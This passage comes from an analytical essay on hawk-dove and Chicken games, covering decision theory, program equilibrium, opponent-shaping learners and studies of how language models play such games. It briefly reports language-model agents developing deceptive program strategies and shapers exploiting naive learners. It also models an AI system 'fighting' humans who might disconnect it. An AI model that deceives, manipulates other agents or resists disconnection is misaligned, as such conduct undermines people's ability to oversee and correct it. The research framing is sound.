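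In hawk-dove, the two theories can lead to different choices even when the resemblance is slight. Suppose an agent thinks its opponent has a 20% chance of being a copy that will do exactly what it does, and is otherwise a stranger who fights 20% of the time. If the agent fights, its opponent is 36% likely to fight, and the agent's expected payoff is 1.48. If it yields, its opponent is 16% likely to fight, and its expected payoff is 1.68, so it should yield according to evidential theory.

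Causal theory treats the opponent's choice as settled, and on that assumption the agent should fight. If it is about to fight, it should put the chance of facing a Hawk at 36%, and yielding instead would earn it less, only 1.28. If it is about to yield, it should put that chance at 16%, and fighting instead would earn it more, 2.88.

Agents that yield in this situation do better on average than agents that fight, and evidential theorists regard this as strong support for their theory. Causal theorists answer that the agents that fight faced worse opponents, and that each would have done even worse by yielding to the opponent it faced.

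The dispute matters only if the agent's choice is evidence about the opponent, which assortment in a population doesn't guarantee. In the earlier example of fixed types with r = 0.2, the types might assort because Hawks live near Hawks. Hawks meet a Hawk 32% of the time, and Doves meet one 12% of the time. An optimizing agent that moves in and knows which neighbourhood it is in already has all the evidence its location provides about its opponents, so its choice adds none. In the Hawks' neighbourhood, fighting earns 1.76 and yielding 1.36. In the Doves' neighbourhood, fighting earns 3.16 and yielding 1.76. Both theories therefore recommend fighting in either neighbourhood, although selection has reduced Hawks to 15% of the population.

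The philosopher Ellery Eells defended evidential theory along similar lines. If a common cause affects both players' choices by shaping their inclinations, an agent that notices its own inclination already has the evidence its choice would have provided. This defense works less well when the players share the whole process of deliberation, not just an initial inclination.

### Where the likeness comes from

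The formulas above take r as given, and small values of r have large effects. D'Arms and colleagues raise this objection to Skyrms's account of fairness. In his model, two players each demand a half, a third or two thirds of a cake, and both get nothing if their demands exceed the whole. With random pairing, a population may end up with everyone demanding half, but many starting points lead to an even mixture of "modest" players, who demand a third, and "greedy" ones, who demand two thirds. If every strategy has an assortment of 0.2, almost every population ends up with everyone demanding half.

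Skyrms justified the assumption that like tends to meet like on the grounds that organisms tend not to disperse far. D'Arms and colleagues accept this for inherited traits, but see no reason to think that people inherit how much they demand. If children learn strategies from parents and neighbours, some assortment is still plausible. Assortment is hardest to justify for rational deliberators, to whom Skyrms also wanted to apply the model. A deliberator surrounded by modest players wouldn't imitate them, since it could get two thirds of the cake by being greedy.

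Deliberators may also choose whom to deal with. Players who demand half want to meet one another, greedy players want to avoid one another because they get nothing when they meet, and modest players get their third from anyone. In simulations where only the players demanding half assort, again at 0.2, the greedy-modest mixture is once more a possible outcome. If greedy players also avoid one another to the same degree, the range of starting points that leads to the mixture grows by about 67%. Penalizing players for being choosy expands it by roughly another 13%.

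These simulations are small, and their numbers depend on how the computer forms pairs, but the underlying point is sound and applies even more strongly to hawk-dove. Hawks and Doves both prefer to meet Doves. With only two types, every extra meeting between a Hawk and a Dove is good for the Hawk and one the Dove would rather avoid, so the sign of r depends on which side has more control over the pairing. If Hawks have more control and r is −0.2, the stable share of Hawks among fixed types rises to 57%, and 27% of contests end in a fight.

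Anyone who predicts restraint from assortment therefore has to identify what causes the assortment and check that this cause would still operate if the players could choose their partners and strategies. Common ancestry may meet this condition for animals with fixed behaviour. For deliberating agents, a shared decision procedure is a better candidate, because neither agent can reason its way to a different answer from the other's.

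### Choosing against an exact copy

Suppose the opponent is an exact copy in an identical situation, so both must fight with the same probability x. If each draws its action independently, each earns 2 − 5x² on average, as in self-play. This is highest at x = 0, where they share and each gets 2. If their random draws coincide, they always take the same action and each earns 2 − 5x on average, which is also highest at x = 0.

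Nobody disputes the conclusion if one person sets x for both copies, since that choice affects both. The disagreement is about the case where each copy chooses for itself. Evidential decision theorists accept the inference, because an agent's decision to share is conclusive evidence that its copy will share too. Douglas Hofstadter defended a similar idea in the 1980s under the name "superrationality". Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, also recommends sharing, but its reason is that an agent should choose as if it were fixing the output of the procedure both copies carry out.

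Causal decision theorists, including Lewis, Allan Gibbard and William Harper, reject the reasoning behind the inference. The economist Ken Binmore also rejects it, and calls the corresponding argument in the prisoner's dilemma the "fallacy of the twins". The agent's choice has no effect on what the copy does, so if the copy is going to share, the agent could get 4 by fighting. Skyrms, himself a leading causal theorist, can consistently accept Jeffrey's rule for calculating fitness while rejecting it as a rule for choice, because fitness is an average over the partners a strategy actually meets.

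Under causal theory, which action looks better depends on what the agent is inclined to do. The agent has reason to think its copy shares its inclination, so yielding looks better if it is inclined to fight, and fighting looks better if it is inclined to yield. Some causal theorists, including Skyrms, have modelled deliberation as a process in which the agent moves towards whichever action currently looks better and updates what it expects others to do. Against an exact copy, this process settles at x = 0.4. Jeffrey's ratifiability test gives the same result, since neither pure action passes it and the 0.4 mix does.

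So in this case a single deliberating agent arrives at the evolutionarily stable mix. The case resembles ordinary self-play training, where each update also holds the opponent fixed, although a policy in training need not reason about its copy. The agent still has no positive reason to randomize, and its expected payoff is 1.2, while two agents that accept the inference get 2 each.

In the war of attrition, two copies that accept the inference both leave at once, and each gets an even chance of the prize, which is worth 2 on average to each. Two copies that reject it may draw their waiting times from the exponential distribution, in which case they gain nothing on average.

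The inference can matter even if the agent is unsure that it faces a copy. Suppose the opponent is either a copy or a stranger who fights with probability q, where q is below 0.4. An evidential agent yields if it thinks the chance of a copy is above (2 − 5q)/(7 − 5q). This threshold is about 17% if strangers fight a fifth of the time, and 29% if they never fight. How an agent could establish that its opponent resembles it, for instance by comparing their programs, is a separate problem.

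Copying an agent may also change the payoffs. The hawk-dove table assumes that each copy wants the prize for itself. If both copies want the same outcome and don't care which of them brings it about, each should count the total payoff, which is −6 if they fight and 4 if one yields or both share. Yielding is then better than fighting by 10 if the other copy fights and equally good if it yields, so causal decision theory recommends yielding too.

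## When the agent can predict, read or steer its opponent

An agent can know what its opponent will do without resembling it. It may have a record of the opponent's earlier contests or a copy of its program. If it meets the same learner often enough, it may also be able to influence what the learner does. Each of these abilities usually helps the first agent to acquire it, but some of them let a stubborn opponent benefit from the agent's sensible response to that stubbornness.

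### Readers among fixed Hawks and Doves

Suppose a population contains lifelong Hawks, lifelong Doves and some "readers", who can tell which type they face and choose the best reply to it. Two readers have no fixed action to recognize in each other, so suppose they play the mix. The payoffs to the type in each row are:

| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove | Against a reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −3 | 4 | 4 |
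| **Dove** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Reader** | 0 | 4 | 1.2 |

In a population of 40% Hawks and 60% Doves, the first reader averages 2.4, twice what everyone else gets, so readers spread. They do as well as Doves against Hawks and better against everyone else, so the Doves die out. The Hawks survive because a reader's best response to a Hawk is to yield. The population ends at about 48% Hawks and 52% readers, the same shares as when two sides can both commit. The spread of readers has lowered the average payoff from 1.2 to 0.62.

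Reading an opponent may also take effort. If it costs a reader c in every contest, the outcome depends on c:

- If c is below about 0.51, the Doves still die out, and Hawks and readers remain.
- If c is between 0.51 and 1.2, all three types coexist. At c = 1, the population settles at 45% Hawks, 42.5% Doves and 12.5% readers, and everyone averages 0.85.
- If c is above 1.2, reading costs more than even the first reader gains from it, and readers die out.

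Everyone is worst off when c is about 0.51, where the average payoff falls to zero. *Evolution of mindsight, transparency and rule-rationality* studies a related model in which agents may have two traits, observing others' preferences and showing their own, each with a small payoff penalty. The population is in equilibrium when nobody has either trait, but not when everyone has both. Agents with the traits can persist, but only as a fluctuating share of the population.

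Readers can also be fooled by appearances. Suppose a mutant looks like a Hawk to readers, but recognizes real Hawks and yields to them. It gets 4 from readers and 0 from Hawks, so it averages about 2.07 while everyone else averages 0.62. Banerjee and Weibull (1993), in *Evolutionary Selection with Discriminating Players*, give a general model in which players condition their behaviour on something they can observe about the opponent. In some earlier examples, such populations had settled on play that wasn't a Nash equilibrium. Banerjee and Weibull find that those examples aren't robust, and that the close connection between selection and Nash equilibrium still holds in a slightly more complex form. In the population of Hawks and readers, two Hawks that meet are not in equilibrium because either would gain by yielding, and the mutant succeeds partly because it does yield.

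### Reasoners who know only the population

An optimizer that knows the share of Hawks but can't tell which opponents are Hawks has a much smaller advantage. In *Evolutionary Selection and Rational Behavior*, Banerjee and Weibull (1995) let optimizers compete with programmed players. The optimizers either correctly anticipate each opponent's strategy, like the readers above, or know only the population's mix of strategies.

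An optimizer of the second kind can only match whichever fixed type is currently doing better. It outperforms Doves when Hawks are scarce and outperforms Hawks when Hawks are common, but it loses this advantage once the population settles at 40% Hawks.

*Evolution of Smart-n Players* (Stahl, 1991) extends this to a hierarchy of reasoners. "Dumb" players always use the same strategy. First-level smart players know the payoffs and what the dumb players do, and choose only actions that could be a best reply given that information. Second-level players also know what the first level does, and so on. When several actions qualify, an inherited preference decides between them. Each kind of player then grows in number in proportion to its payoff.

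As long as smartness has an upper limit, the dumb players never die out. If total play settles, every level that was present at the start keeps some share of the population. Stahl explains that "being right is just as good as being smart", because a player that happens to inherit a good strategy can use it without reasoning. If reasoning reduces a player's payoff by an amount that grows without limit as the levels rise, the highest levels disappear. He leaves open whether increasingly smart players could take over when there is no upper limit and play never settles.

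The same indifference can protect even players who inherit a dominated strategy. According to *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior* (1992), players who inherit the rule of choosing a best reply to the previous period's population need not drive them out.

A single fixed game, however, is easy for programmed players. A fixed rule of fighting 40% of the time suits only one ratio of prize to injury. Stahl replies that in populations that face many games, "dumb" players could inherit a separate action for each. Ten games with two actions each would require 1,024 types, so this reply becomes less convincing as the number of games grows. *Adaptive Behavior in Variable Games Requires Theory of Mind* reports simulated tournaments in which the game varied. Fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat did very badly, and agents that inferred others' beliefs and desires had a clear advantage.

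### When shallow reasoning pays

Experiments suggest that most people facing an unfamiliar game reason only a step or two ahead. Mohlin (2009), in *Evolution of Theories of Mind in Strategic Interactions*, asks why selection would leave them that way. In his main model, type 0 chooses each action with equal probability. Type 1 assumes everyone else is type 0 and chooses the best reply. Type 2 assumes everyone else is type 0 or type 1, in their true proportions, and higher types follow the same pattern. The types then spread or shrink according to the replicator dynamics.

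If players can't see one another's types, the overall share of Hawk play in hawk-dove converges to the stable mix, and no population of a single type is stable. In the standard example, type 0 fights half the time, and type 1 expects 50% Hawks and therefore yields. In a population of 20% type 0, 50% type 1 and 30% type 2, type 2 leaves its own type out of its estimate, expects to meet a Hawk 14% of the time, and therefore fights. Type 0 then contributes 10% and type 2 contributes 30%, so the overall frequency of fighting is 40%, which is the stable mix. Everyone earns 1.2, although types 1 and 2 are both badly wrong about their opponents.

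Mohlin then lets higher types recognize lower ones, but not the reverse. He reports that, in games like hawk-dove, type 0 dies out and the remaining types end up equally common, provided there are enough of them. In the standard example with types 0, 1 and 2, this would mean that half the population is type 1 and half is type 2.

That prediction fails with the standard payoffs, which give a Hawk 4 and a Dove 0 when they meet. Mohlin's condition for "enough" types corresponds to a simplified table in which both get 0. The simplification leaves every best reply unchanged, so it is harmless when opponents act the same way towards everyone. But when opponents respond to a player's type, the difference between getting 4 and getting 0 matters a great deal.

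With the standard payoffs, type 2 recognizes type 1 as a Dove and takes the whole prize from it, so type 1 dies out. Type 0 decides by coin toss whether to fight. It fights often enough that the types that recognize it yield, so it averages 3 against them. Type 2 averages only 1 against type 0, but that is more than the 0.75 type 0 averages against itself, so neither type eliminates the other. The population settles at about 88% type 0 and 12% type 2.

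The failure strengthens Mohlin's broader point that a less sophisticated player can have a commitment advantage over a more sophisticated opponent that observes it. The published version, *Evolution of theories of mind* (Mohlin, 2012), also concludes that lower types coexist with higher ones under plausible conditions, and extends the model to players who reason from the average of past play.

### Programs that read each other

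An agent that reads its opponent's program can learn how the opponent will respond to it in particular, whereas recognizing the opponent's type shows how the opponent behaves towards people in general. Moshe Tennenholtz built a theory of such encounters in 2004, and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) restates its central definition. Each player submits a program, each program reads the other's source code, and the programs then choose the actions. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

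In hawk-dove, a player can submit a program that plays Dove if the other program is identical to it and Hawk otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 2. A player that submits anything else faces a Hawk and gets at most 0. Neither can gain by switching, so sharing is an equilibrium even though the contest happens only once.

Causal decision theory also recommends submitting the matching program, because submitting a different one would *cause* the other program to fight. This result therefore doesn't depend on the disputed reasoning about exact copies.

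The same trick supports many other outcomes, which makes forecasting difficult. Tennenholtz proved, in what game theorists call a folk theorem, that players who can punish any program other than the expected one can sustain any payoffs they could produce by randomizing independently. This works as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the other could force on it. In hawk-dove that payoff is 0, because a player can always yield.

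Suppose the two programs fight each other with probabilities x and y. The players then get

2 + 2(x − y) − 5xy and 2 − 2(x − y) − 5xy.

Suitable choices of x and y can produce any two non-negative payoffs that add up to no more than 4. One equilibrium gives each player 2, and another gives them 3 and 1. In a third, each plays Hawk about 63% of the time and averages a payoff of zero. This is an equilibrium because any player that submitted a less aggressive program would face an opponent that always plays Hawk. Across these equilibria, the share of contests that end in a fight ranges from 0% to 40%. An observer can no longer predict much from the prize and injury cost, and has to base a forecast on the programs.

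Exact matching is also a fragile way to cooperate. Suppose two developers who want to share both write the program above, but one adds a comment to the code. The programs are no longer identical, so they fight and each side gets −3.

Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) replaces the comparison of texts with simulation. In hawk-dove, his simplest program would share immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it would simulate the other program's move against it and copy that move. Without the chance of sharing immediately, two such programs would simulate each other forever. With ε = 0.05, the chain of simulations stops after 20 steps on average. The last program in the chain shares and each earlier one copies that decision, so both programs share even if their code is worded differently.

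In the standard example this program isn't quite in equilibrium with itself. A player that submits a program which fights with probability p changes its payoff by

2εp − 5(1 − ε)p².

This is positive for a small enough p, because a player gains 2 by fighting a Dove and loses 2 by facing a Hawk instead of sharing with a Dove, and the copying happens slightly less than every time. But with ε = 0.05 the largest possible gain is about 0.0005, so few players would have reason to try it.

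Another repair uses proofs. In a 2014 paper on the prisoner's dilemma, Mihály Bárász and colleagues studied programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate with them. When two such programs meet, a result in mathematical logic called Löb's theorem implies that both proofs succeed, even though each program's choice depends on the other's. Again, the programs don't have to be identical.

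In most real encounters, an agent sees only part of its opponent's code or has to guess at it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* therefore introduces partial transparency, in which a program receives only a belief about the other program. In a simple hawk-dove version, suppose honest programs always recognize each other and share, and they detect an impostor, which always fights, with probability d. The impostor averages 4 − 7d and an honest program averages 2, so a check that catches impostors more than 2/7 of the time (about 29%) is enough to deter this kind of cheating. A check that sometimes mistook honest programs for impostors would be less useful, because it would start needless fights.

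Language models can now write and inspect such programs. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) had models predict and classify one another's program strategies, and studied how the models' programs interacted in pairs and in evolving populations. Cooperative, payoff-maximizing and deceptive strategies all emerged. Since a program can be deceptive, access to its source code helps an agent only if the agent can work out what the code will do.

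### Learners that allow for the other's learning

An agent that can't read its opponent's plans may still be able to change them. If the opponent learns from experience, the agent's behaviour now affects what the opponent does later. Researchers call the deliberate use of this influence "opponent shaping". They use the term "naive learner" for a learner that ignores this influence and treats its opponent as a fixed part of its surroundings.

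An early method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness or LOLA (Foerster and colleagues, 2018), adds the expected effect on the opponent's next update to the agent's own. Let the agent fight with probability x and a naive opponent with probability y. The opponent changes y by a step size η times the amount by which fighting beats yielding, or η(2 − 5x). The agent reasons as follows:

- Raising x makes the opponent's next y lower, by 5η for each unit of x.
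- Each unit by which y falls is worth 2 + 5x to the agent.
- The usual advantage of fighting, 2 − 5y, therefore gains an extra term, 5η(2 + 5x).

The extra term is always positive, so LOLA pushes the agent towards fighting. If the agent and a naive learner both start at 0.4, the agent fights more, the opponent learns to yield, and the agent ends up with the whole prize.

Two LOLA learners can do each other serious harm, because each wrongly treats the other as naive. When both fight every time, each has a push towards fighting of 35η − 3. If η is above about 0.086, this push is positive and neither backs down, although each gets −3. If their starting points are far enough apart, one may still learn to yield before both reach that point. But once η exceeds 0.3, even a learner facing a certain Hawk expects its own fighting to make the Hawk fight less, and both always end up fighting. In 2022,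 Willi and colleagues proposed a version of LOLA meant to make what such learners assume about each other consistent with what they actually do.

LOLA's best-known early success was in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where LOLA agents trained against each other developed tit-for-tat. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, list the method's weaknesses: it requires the opponent's learning rule, its calculations are noisy, and it accounts for only the immediate effect on the opponent. A 2022 successor, Model-Free Opponent Shaping, learns from experience how an opponent changes over many updates and outperformed LOLA agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

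Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted this second approach to language models. Two copies of a small open model, gemma-2-2b-it, played repeated games of 20 rounds, each producing one token per round. A naive learner updated after every game, while a shaper updated only after five games, when it had played against the opponent as it changed. The shaper also received a running count of past outcomes.

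One of the games was Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and choose whether to swerve. It has the same structure as hawk-dove, with going straight in the place of fighting. Both get 2 if they swerve and −5 if neither does. If only one swerves, it gets 1 and the other gets 3. The stable mix is to go straight one time in seven, for an average payoff of about 1.86. After training, the average payoffs per round were:

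| Players | First player | Second player | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | 2.00 | 2.00 | One side swerved, but which side varied between runs |
| Shaper (first) and naive learner | 2.98 | 1.01 | The naive learner swerved |

In each of the ten baseline runs, one player ended up with about 3 and the other with about 1, so the average of 2.00 each did not come from an agreement to swerve, which would have given the same payoff. As the two-population model predicts, play settled on one side yielding rather than on the mix. The shaper determined which side yielded by sharply reducing its own swerving early in training, and the naive learner adapted. The result was nearly the same whether the naive learner started out swerving about 25%, 50% or 75% of the time.

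Garcia Segura and colleagues also tested whether the shaper won only because it had more information. They gave one of two naive learners a count of the outcomes so far in the current game. That learner averaged 2.60 and its opponent 1.38, but the advantage came from a favourable start. When they changed the opponent's starting behaviour, the better-informed learner got 1.00 and its opponent got 3.00. A shaper facing the same altered opponent still got almost 3.

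The same method had different effects in other games:

- **Prisoner's dilemma.** Two naive learners ended in mutual defection, for 1 each. A shaper got 3.96 out of a possible 4, and left its opponent with 0.10.
- **Matching pennies.** Two naive learners stayed close to the even mix, but only after the researchers lowered their learning rate, because they had otherwise settled on fixed actions. A shaper won almost every round.
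- **Stag hunt.** In this game both players do best if both choose the riskier action. Naive learners failed to coordinate on it in 90% of runs and averaged 1.30. With a shaper present, both averaged 3.96.

Steering an opponent can help or exploit the opponent, depending on whether the two sides want the same outcome. In Chicken they want different outcomes, and the steering agent gets what a committed Hawk would get without having to visibly commit.

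These figures are better evidence of what a shaper can do to a poor strategist than of what would happen between capable agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, the naive learner could have earned at least 1 per round by always defecting, but it kept cooperating and earned 0.10. An opponent that understood the payoffs would have stopped cooperating. The model is also very small by current standards, and the players could not talk. The Chicken results pair a shaper with a naive learner, so they don't show whether two shapers would become a Hawk and a Dove or would crash, as two LOLA learners with large step sizes do.

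### Which assumption each ability breaks

The evolutionary prediction still holds if an optimizer knows only the population's share of Hawks, because its choices push the overall share of Hawk play towards 40%. Each of the other abilities violates an assumption of the ESS test.

The usual stability test for hawk-dove considers only strategies that treat all opponents alike. It therefore leaves out readers, which adjust their play to each opponent's strategy and can invade a population of 40% lifelong Hawks and 60% lifelong Doves. Readers can also invade a population in which everyone plays Hawk with probability 0.4, even though reading gives them no useful information there, since every reply to that mix earns an average of 1.2. Because of this tie, the second ESS condition requires randomizers to do better against readers than readers do against one another. If readers break the tie by playing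 Hawk, randomizers average −1.2 against them while readers average 1.2 against one another, so the condition fails and readers spread.

Programs that read code break the assumption that an opponent's action stays the same when a player changes its strategy. Suppose a few copies of the matching program enter a population of randomizers. They earn 1.2 when they fight randomizers, the same as randomizers earn against one another, but they earn 2 when they share with each other. The 0.4 mix is therefore no longer an ESS once such programs are possible. The matching program is an ESS, because it earns 2 against itself and any other program earns at most 0 against it. But the same program with an added comment is also an ESS, so evolutionary stability doesn't predict which version a population will use, or whether two populations will use compatible versions.

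Opponent shaping depends on the opponent changing its behaviour in response to the agent, whereas the ESS test calculates a rare mutant's payoff with the residents' behaviour held fixed. Treating behaviour as fixed is a reasonable approximation in a large, anonymous population, which hardly responds to any one member, but a poor one for two learners that meet repeatedly, because the opponent learns mostly from the agent's behaviour.

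## Putting claims about AI through the checks

Writers often base published claims about AI on an evolutionary result without stating who makes up the population, how its members adjust or what the payoffs measure. Some of these claims hold for a population but not for a single system.

### A forecast for humans and AI

Doreswamy and Horstmanshof use the hawk-dove game to predict mixed-strategy equilibria between humans and AI, "with neither cooperation nor competition dominating". They count systems such as ChatGPT and Claude as an AI population, so the forecast could describe populations rather than any one system. But humans and AI systems would then be two populations that can tell each other apart and adjust separately. Under those conditions, with the standard payoffs, a 40% rate of fighting on both sides is an unstable saddle point, and one side would probably end up fighting while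 the other yields. A stable mix would require humans and AI systems to belong to one pool, meet at random and ignore which kind they are facing.

The responses they describe don't fit hawk-dove either. They expect aggression to provoke aggression, and restraint on both sides to allow cooperation, but in hawk-dove the best reply is to play Dove against a Hawk and Hawk against a Dove. Players who fight Hawks and share with Doves are more like the "matchers" from the earlier preferences example. Two such sides can settle on sharing or on fighting, but not on a stable mix.

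The payoffs matter too, and Doreswamy and Horstmanshof don't give any. Suppose disconnecting a system does humans fairly little harm, so that an injury lowers their payoff by 3 but still lowers the system's by 10. Humans then earn 0.5 by fighting a Hawk and 0 by yielding, so they should fight no matter what the system does, and the system should yield. If disconnection would do humans great harm, they should yield to any system that they expect will fight, so this case doesn't produce a balance either.

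Their other two forecasts are harder to fault because they rule out so little. They conclude from the iterated prisoner's dilemma that repeated interaction could lead to cooperation, escalation or convergence. They use the war of attrition to predict sharing conventions, "optimal contest durations" or asymmetric equilibria. An asymmetric outcome does suit two sides that can tell each other apart, but predicting which side would give way requires knowing how much each side values the prize, how much it loses by waiting, and how likely it thinks the other is to hold out forever. Either side might also bind itself in advance, for example by passing a law, which the basic models don't allow for.

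### Populations that include AI agents

Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* that even a small share of artificial agents can have "disproportionate effects on population-level outcomes". The models behind this claim place agents with fixed behaviour among individuals who adapt, and track the outcome with the replicator equation or a random process. The claim needs only the population reading, and because the artificial agents' behaviour is fixed, there is no need to explain why they would choose it.

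Han and colleagues also cite two supporting experiments. In one, a few bots that behaved partly at random helped people coordinate on a network. In the other, players who always cooperated stabilized cooperation among more self-interested people.

The size of the effect depends on the game, and in hawk-dove it can be zero. Suppose bots that always play Dove make up 10% of a population, and people can't recognize them. People do better by fighting as long as fewer than 40% of all opponents are Hawks, so the share of people who fight rises from 40% to 44%. Fights still make up 16% of contests, and the bots don't reduce that rate until they exceed 60% of the population.

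If people can recognize the bots, they fight them every time and take the whole prize, which raises people's average from 1.2 to 1.48. A rule requiring AI agents to identify themselves could therefore change the outcome even if the agents behave as before. Han and colleagues point out that differences in transparency could greatly affect what people expect of artificial agents.

They also note that most models treat artificial agents as independent, although one company may own many of them. A company that sets the policy for a thousand agents is one large player, like the company in the earlier example that has disputes with thousands of customers.

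### Selection and choice in a language-model tournament

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports seven evolutionary tournaments of the iterated prisoner's dilemma that included language models. Six began with 24 agents: two copies each of ten standard strategies, such as tit-for-tat, and two copies each of a Google and an OpenAI model. In each of five phases, every agent played every other agent. In each round, both players scored 3 points if they cooperated and 1 if they defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 5 and the cooperator 0. After each round the match ended with a fixed probability, which the models knew.

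Between phases, a reproduction rule multiplied each strategy's numbers by the square of its score relative to the average, then rounded and restored the total to 24. For the newer pair of models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, the results without added mutation were:

| Chance that the match ends after each round | Gemini's cooperation rate | OpenAI's cooperation rate | Gemini agents, first to last phase | OpenAI agents, first to last phase |
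|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% | 2 to 2 | 2 to 3 |
| 25% | 77% | 87% | 2 to 2 | 2 to 2 |
| 75% | 2% | 96% | 2 to 16 | 2 to 0 |

The cooperation rates measure what the models chose within games, while the reproduction rule then determined the number of agents running each model. The models kept no memory from one match to the next, so a copy of Gemini in the fifth phase was the same player as a copy in the first. Selection made Gemini more common when matches were short, but it didn't make Gemini more likely to defect, and it removed OpenAI's model without making that model less cooperative.

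Ordinary optimization explains Gemini's change of behaviour. Against tit-for-tat, always cooperating earns an average of 12 points if the game has a 25% chance of ending after each round, while always defecting earns 8. If that chance is 75%, cooperating earns 4 and defecting earns about 5.3, so an agent told to maximize its score, as these models were, has a good reason to defect. OpenAI's model received the same information and cooperated more.

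The tournaments are weaker evidence about evolutionary stability. In the tournament in the table's second row, none of the twelve strategies gained or lost agents, and Payne and Alloui-Cros call that population remarkably stable. But because of the rounding, a strategy with two agents stays at two unless its score is about 12% above the average or 13% below it. Even the strategy that moved at random kept both its agents. This kind of stability doesn't show that the population could resist a new strategy, and Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once.

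The seventh tournament added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. Claude and OpenAI's model each cooperated about 96% of the time, and Gemini 93%. Claude was the most likely to resume cooperating after a partner had exploited it. Each model started with four agents. Claude grew to five, Gemini grew to six and OpenAI's model fell to three. Similar cooperation rates can therefore lead to different evolutionary results.

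The models also wrote a short rationale for each of their nearly 32,000 moves. Two language models classified a random tenth of these rationales by whether they mentioned how long the match might last and whether they guessed at the opponent's strategy, and their classifications largely agreed. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the models reason about both, and that this affects their moves. A written reason can accompany a move without causing it, so the change in Gemini's behaviour is stronger evidence than its rationales that it took the length of the match into account.

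Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, are more cautious about comparing language models with evolution. They have language models play companies racing to develop AI. Each round, a company chooses either safe development or faster, unsafe development that may make the winner lose everything. In an evolutionary model of the race, the most common strategy is to always choose unsafe development when the maximum risk is 10%, to start unsafe and then copy the rival at 60%, and to start safe and then copy the rival at 90%. Pham and colleagues use these results only as a rough benchmark, because a language model's games against itself are "not samples from an evolutionary population". They also found that a model could recall the rules well but still lose track of the race or miscalculate its expected payoff. A model that makes such mistakes may not be maximizing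 the payoffs in the table.

### How language models play hawk-dove

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told five recent models to maximize their points in a game of Chicken and asked each for a mixed strategy. Two drivers who swerve get 0 each, and two who go straight get −10 each. If only one goes straight, it gets 1 and the other gets −1. Adding 1 to every payoff turns this into hawk-dove with V = 2 and C = 20, so V/C is 10%. When the prompt said nothing about the opponent's similarity, most of the models answered that they would go straight about 10% of the time.

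Information about the opponent changed the answers. Kundu and colleagues told the models that the other agent's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to theirs. Most then went straight less often, and usually never. They also propose an equilibrium in which a player who considers changing its strategy expects the other to make the same change with a probability equal to their similarity, b. In this game, that gives a probability of going straight of

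0.1(1 − b)/(1 + b).

This is the earlier formula for randomizers with assortment, with b in place of r. It predicts going straight about 8% of the time at a similarity of 10% and 3% of the time at a similarity of 50%. Most of the models went straight less often than that. When the stated similarity was zero, however, Gemini went straight 30% of the time and Gemma always did. Their rationale was that a completely different opponent wouldn't make the same choice, so they could go straight without risking a crash.

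A model can name the right probability and still fail to act on it. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested both steps with six models. In one task, he told them to choose between two letters with stated probabilities. When the probabilities were unequal and the models reasoned before answering, they almost always chose the more likely letter. A model that behaved this way in hawk-dove would almost never fight if told to fight 40% of the time. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, likewise found that models could work out the right mixed strategy in a game but failed to carry it out. In Foster's task, access to a random-number tool cut the average error from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less.

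Foster also used a version of matching pennies in which one player's prize for a particular match varies. As in hawk-dove, a larger prize does not change that player's own equilibrium mix, which stays at 50%. But when the prize was eight times the base amount, all six models chose the action that could win it, each at least 95% of the time. People had behaved similarly in an earlier experiment. A model might therefore also fight more in hawk-dove when the prize is worth more to it alone, but this still needs a direct test.

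Many of the models' written answers contained the correct equilibrium, followed by an argument for a single action. Choosing a single action isn't irrational against an opponent playing the equilibrium strategy, but in matching pennies an opponent who learns which action a model favours can exploit it.

Foster's results also show that an overall frequency can mislead. When the prizes were equal, three of the models chose the action listed first in the prompt in all but 10 of 4,320 replies. He had listed each action first equally often, so the overall frequencies came out at 50%, as if the models were randomizing.

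Models that choose actions instead of naming probabilities also vary greatly in Chicken. Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, paired ten open-weight models. Granite 4.1 8B went straight in 96% of rounds, while the smaller and larger models in the same family never did. The two that never went straight had the highest average payoffs, and Granite 8B had the lowest, so opponents in this group went straight often enough to make swerving the better action. Knowing the payoffs and the developer wouldn't have been enough to predict how one of these models would play.

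In *NetworkGames* (2025), language-model agents with assigned personalities played Snowdrift, a version of Chicken. Overall, they cooperated 53% of the time and played Hawk the other 47%, but the rates had a standard deviation of 31 percentage points.

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 379 Chicken scenarios based on real-world AI risks. Overall, 77% of choices maximized the two sides' total payoff, with individual models ranging from 36% to 92%. These figures can't simply be converted into Hawk rates, because in many of the scenarios the total is just as high when one side yields as when both do. This is true of the standard example, where two players who each play Hawk with probability 0.4 would reach the highest total in 84% of outcomes.

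Framing also affects play, although much of the evidence comes from other games. In Kundu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, Gemma cooperated at high levels of "similarity", but when the prompt described the same information as "difference", it cooperated only if the difference was zero. Multiplying all payoffs by 3 or 10 had little effect, as expected for an agent maximizing its own points. Increasing the benefit of cooperation made most models cooperate at lower levels of similarity.

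These experiments suggest that V/C is somewhat useful for predicting the probability a model will name in a textbook game, but of little use for predicting what the model will do. They also mostly test models that don't learn during the experiment. When two small models kept learning in the opponent-shaping experiment, one learned to swerve and the other to go straight.

### When developers keep what succeeds

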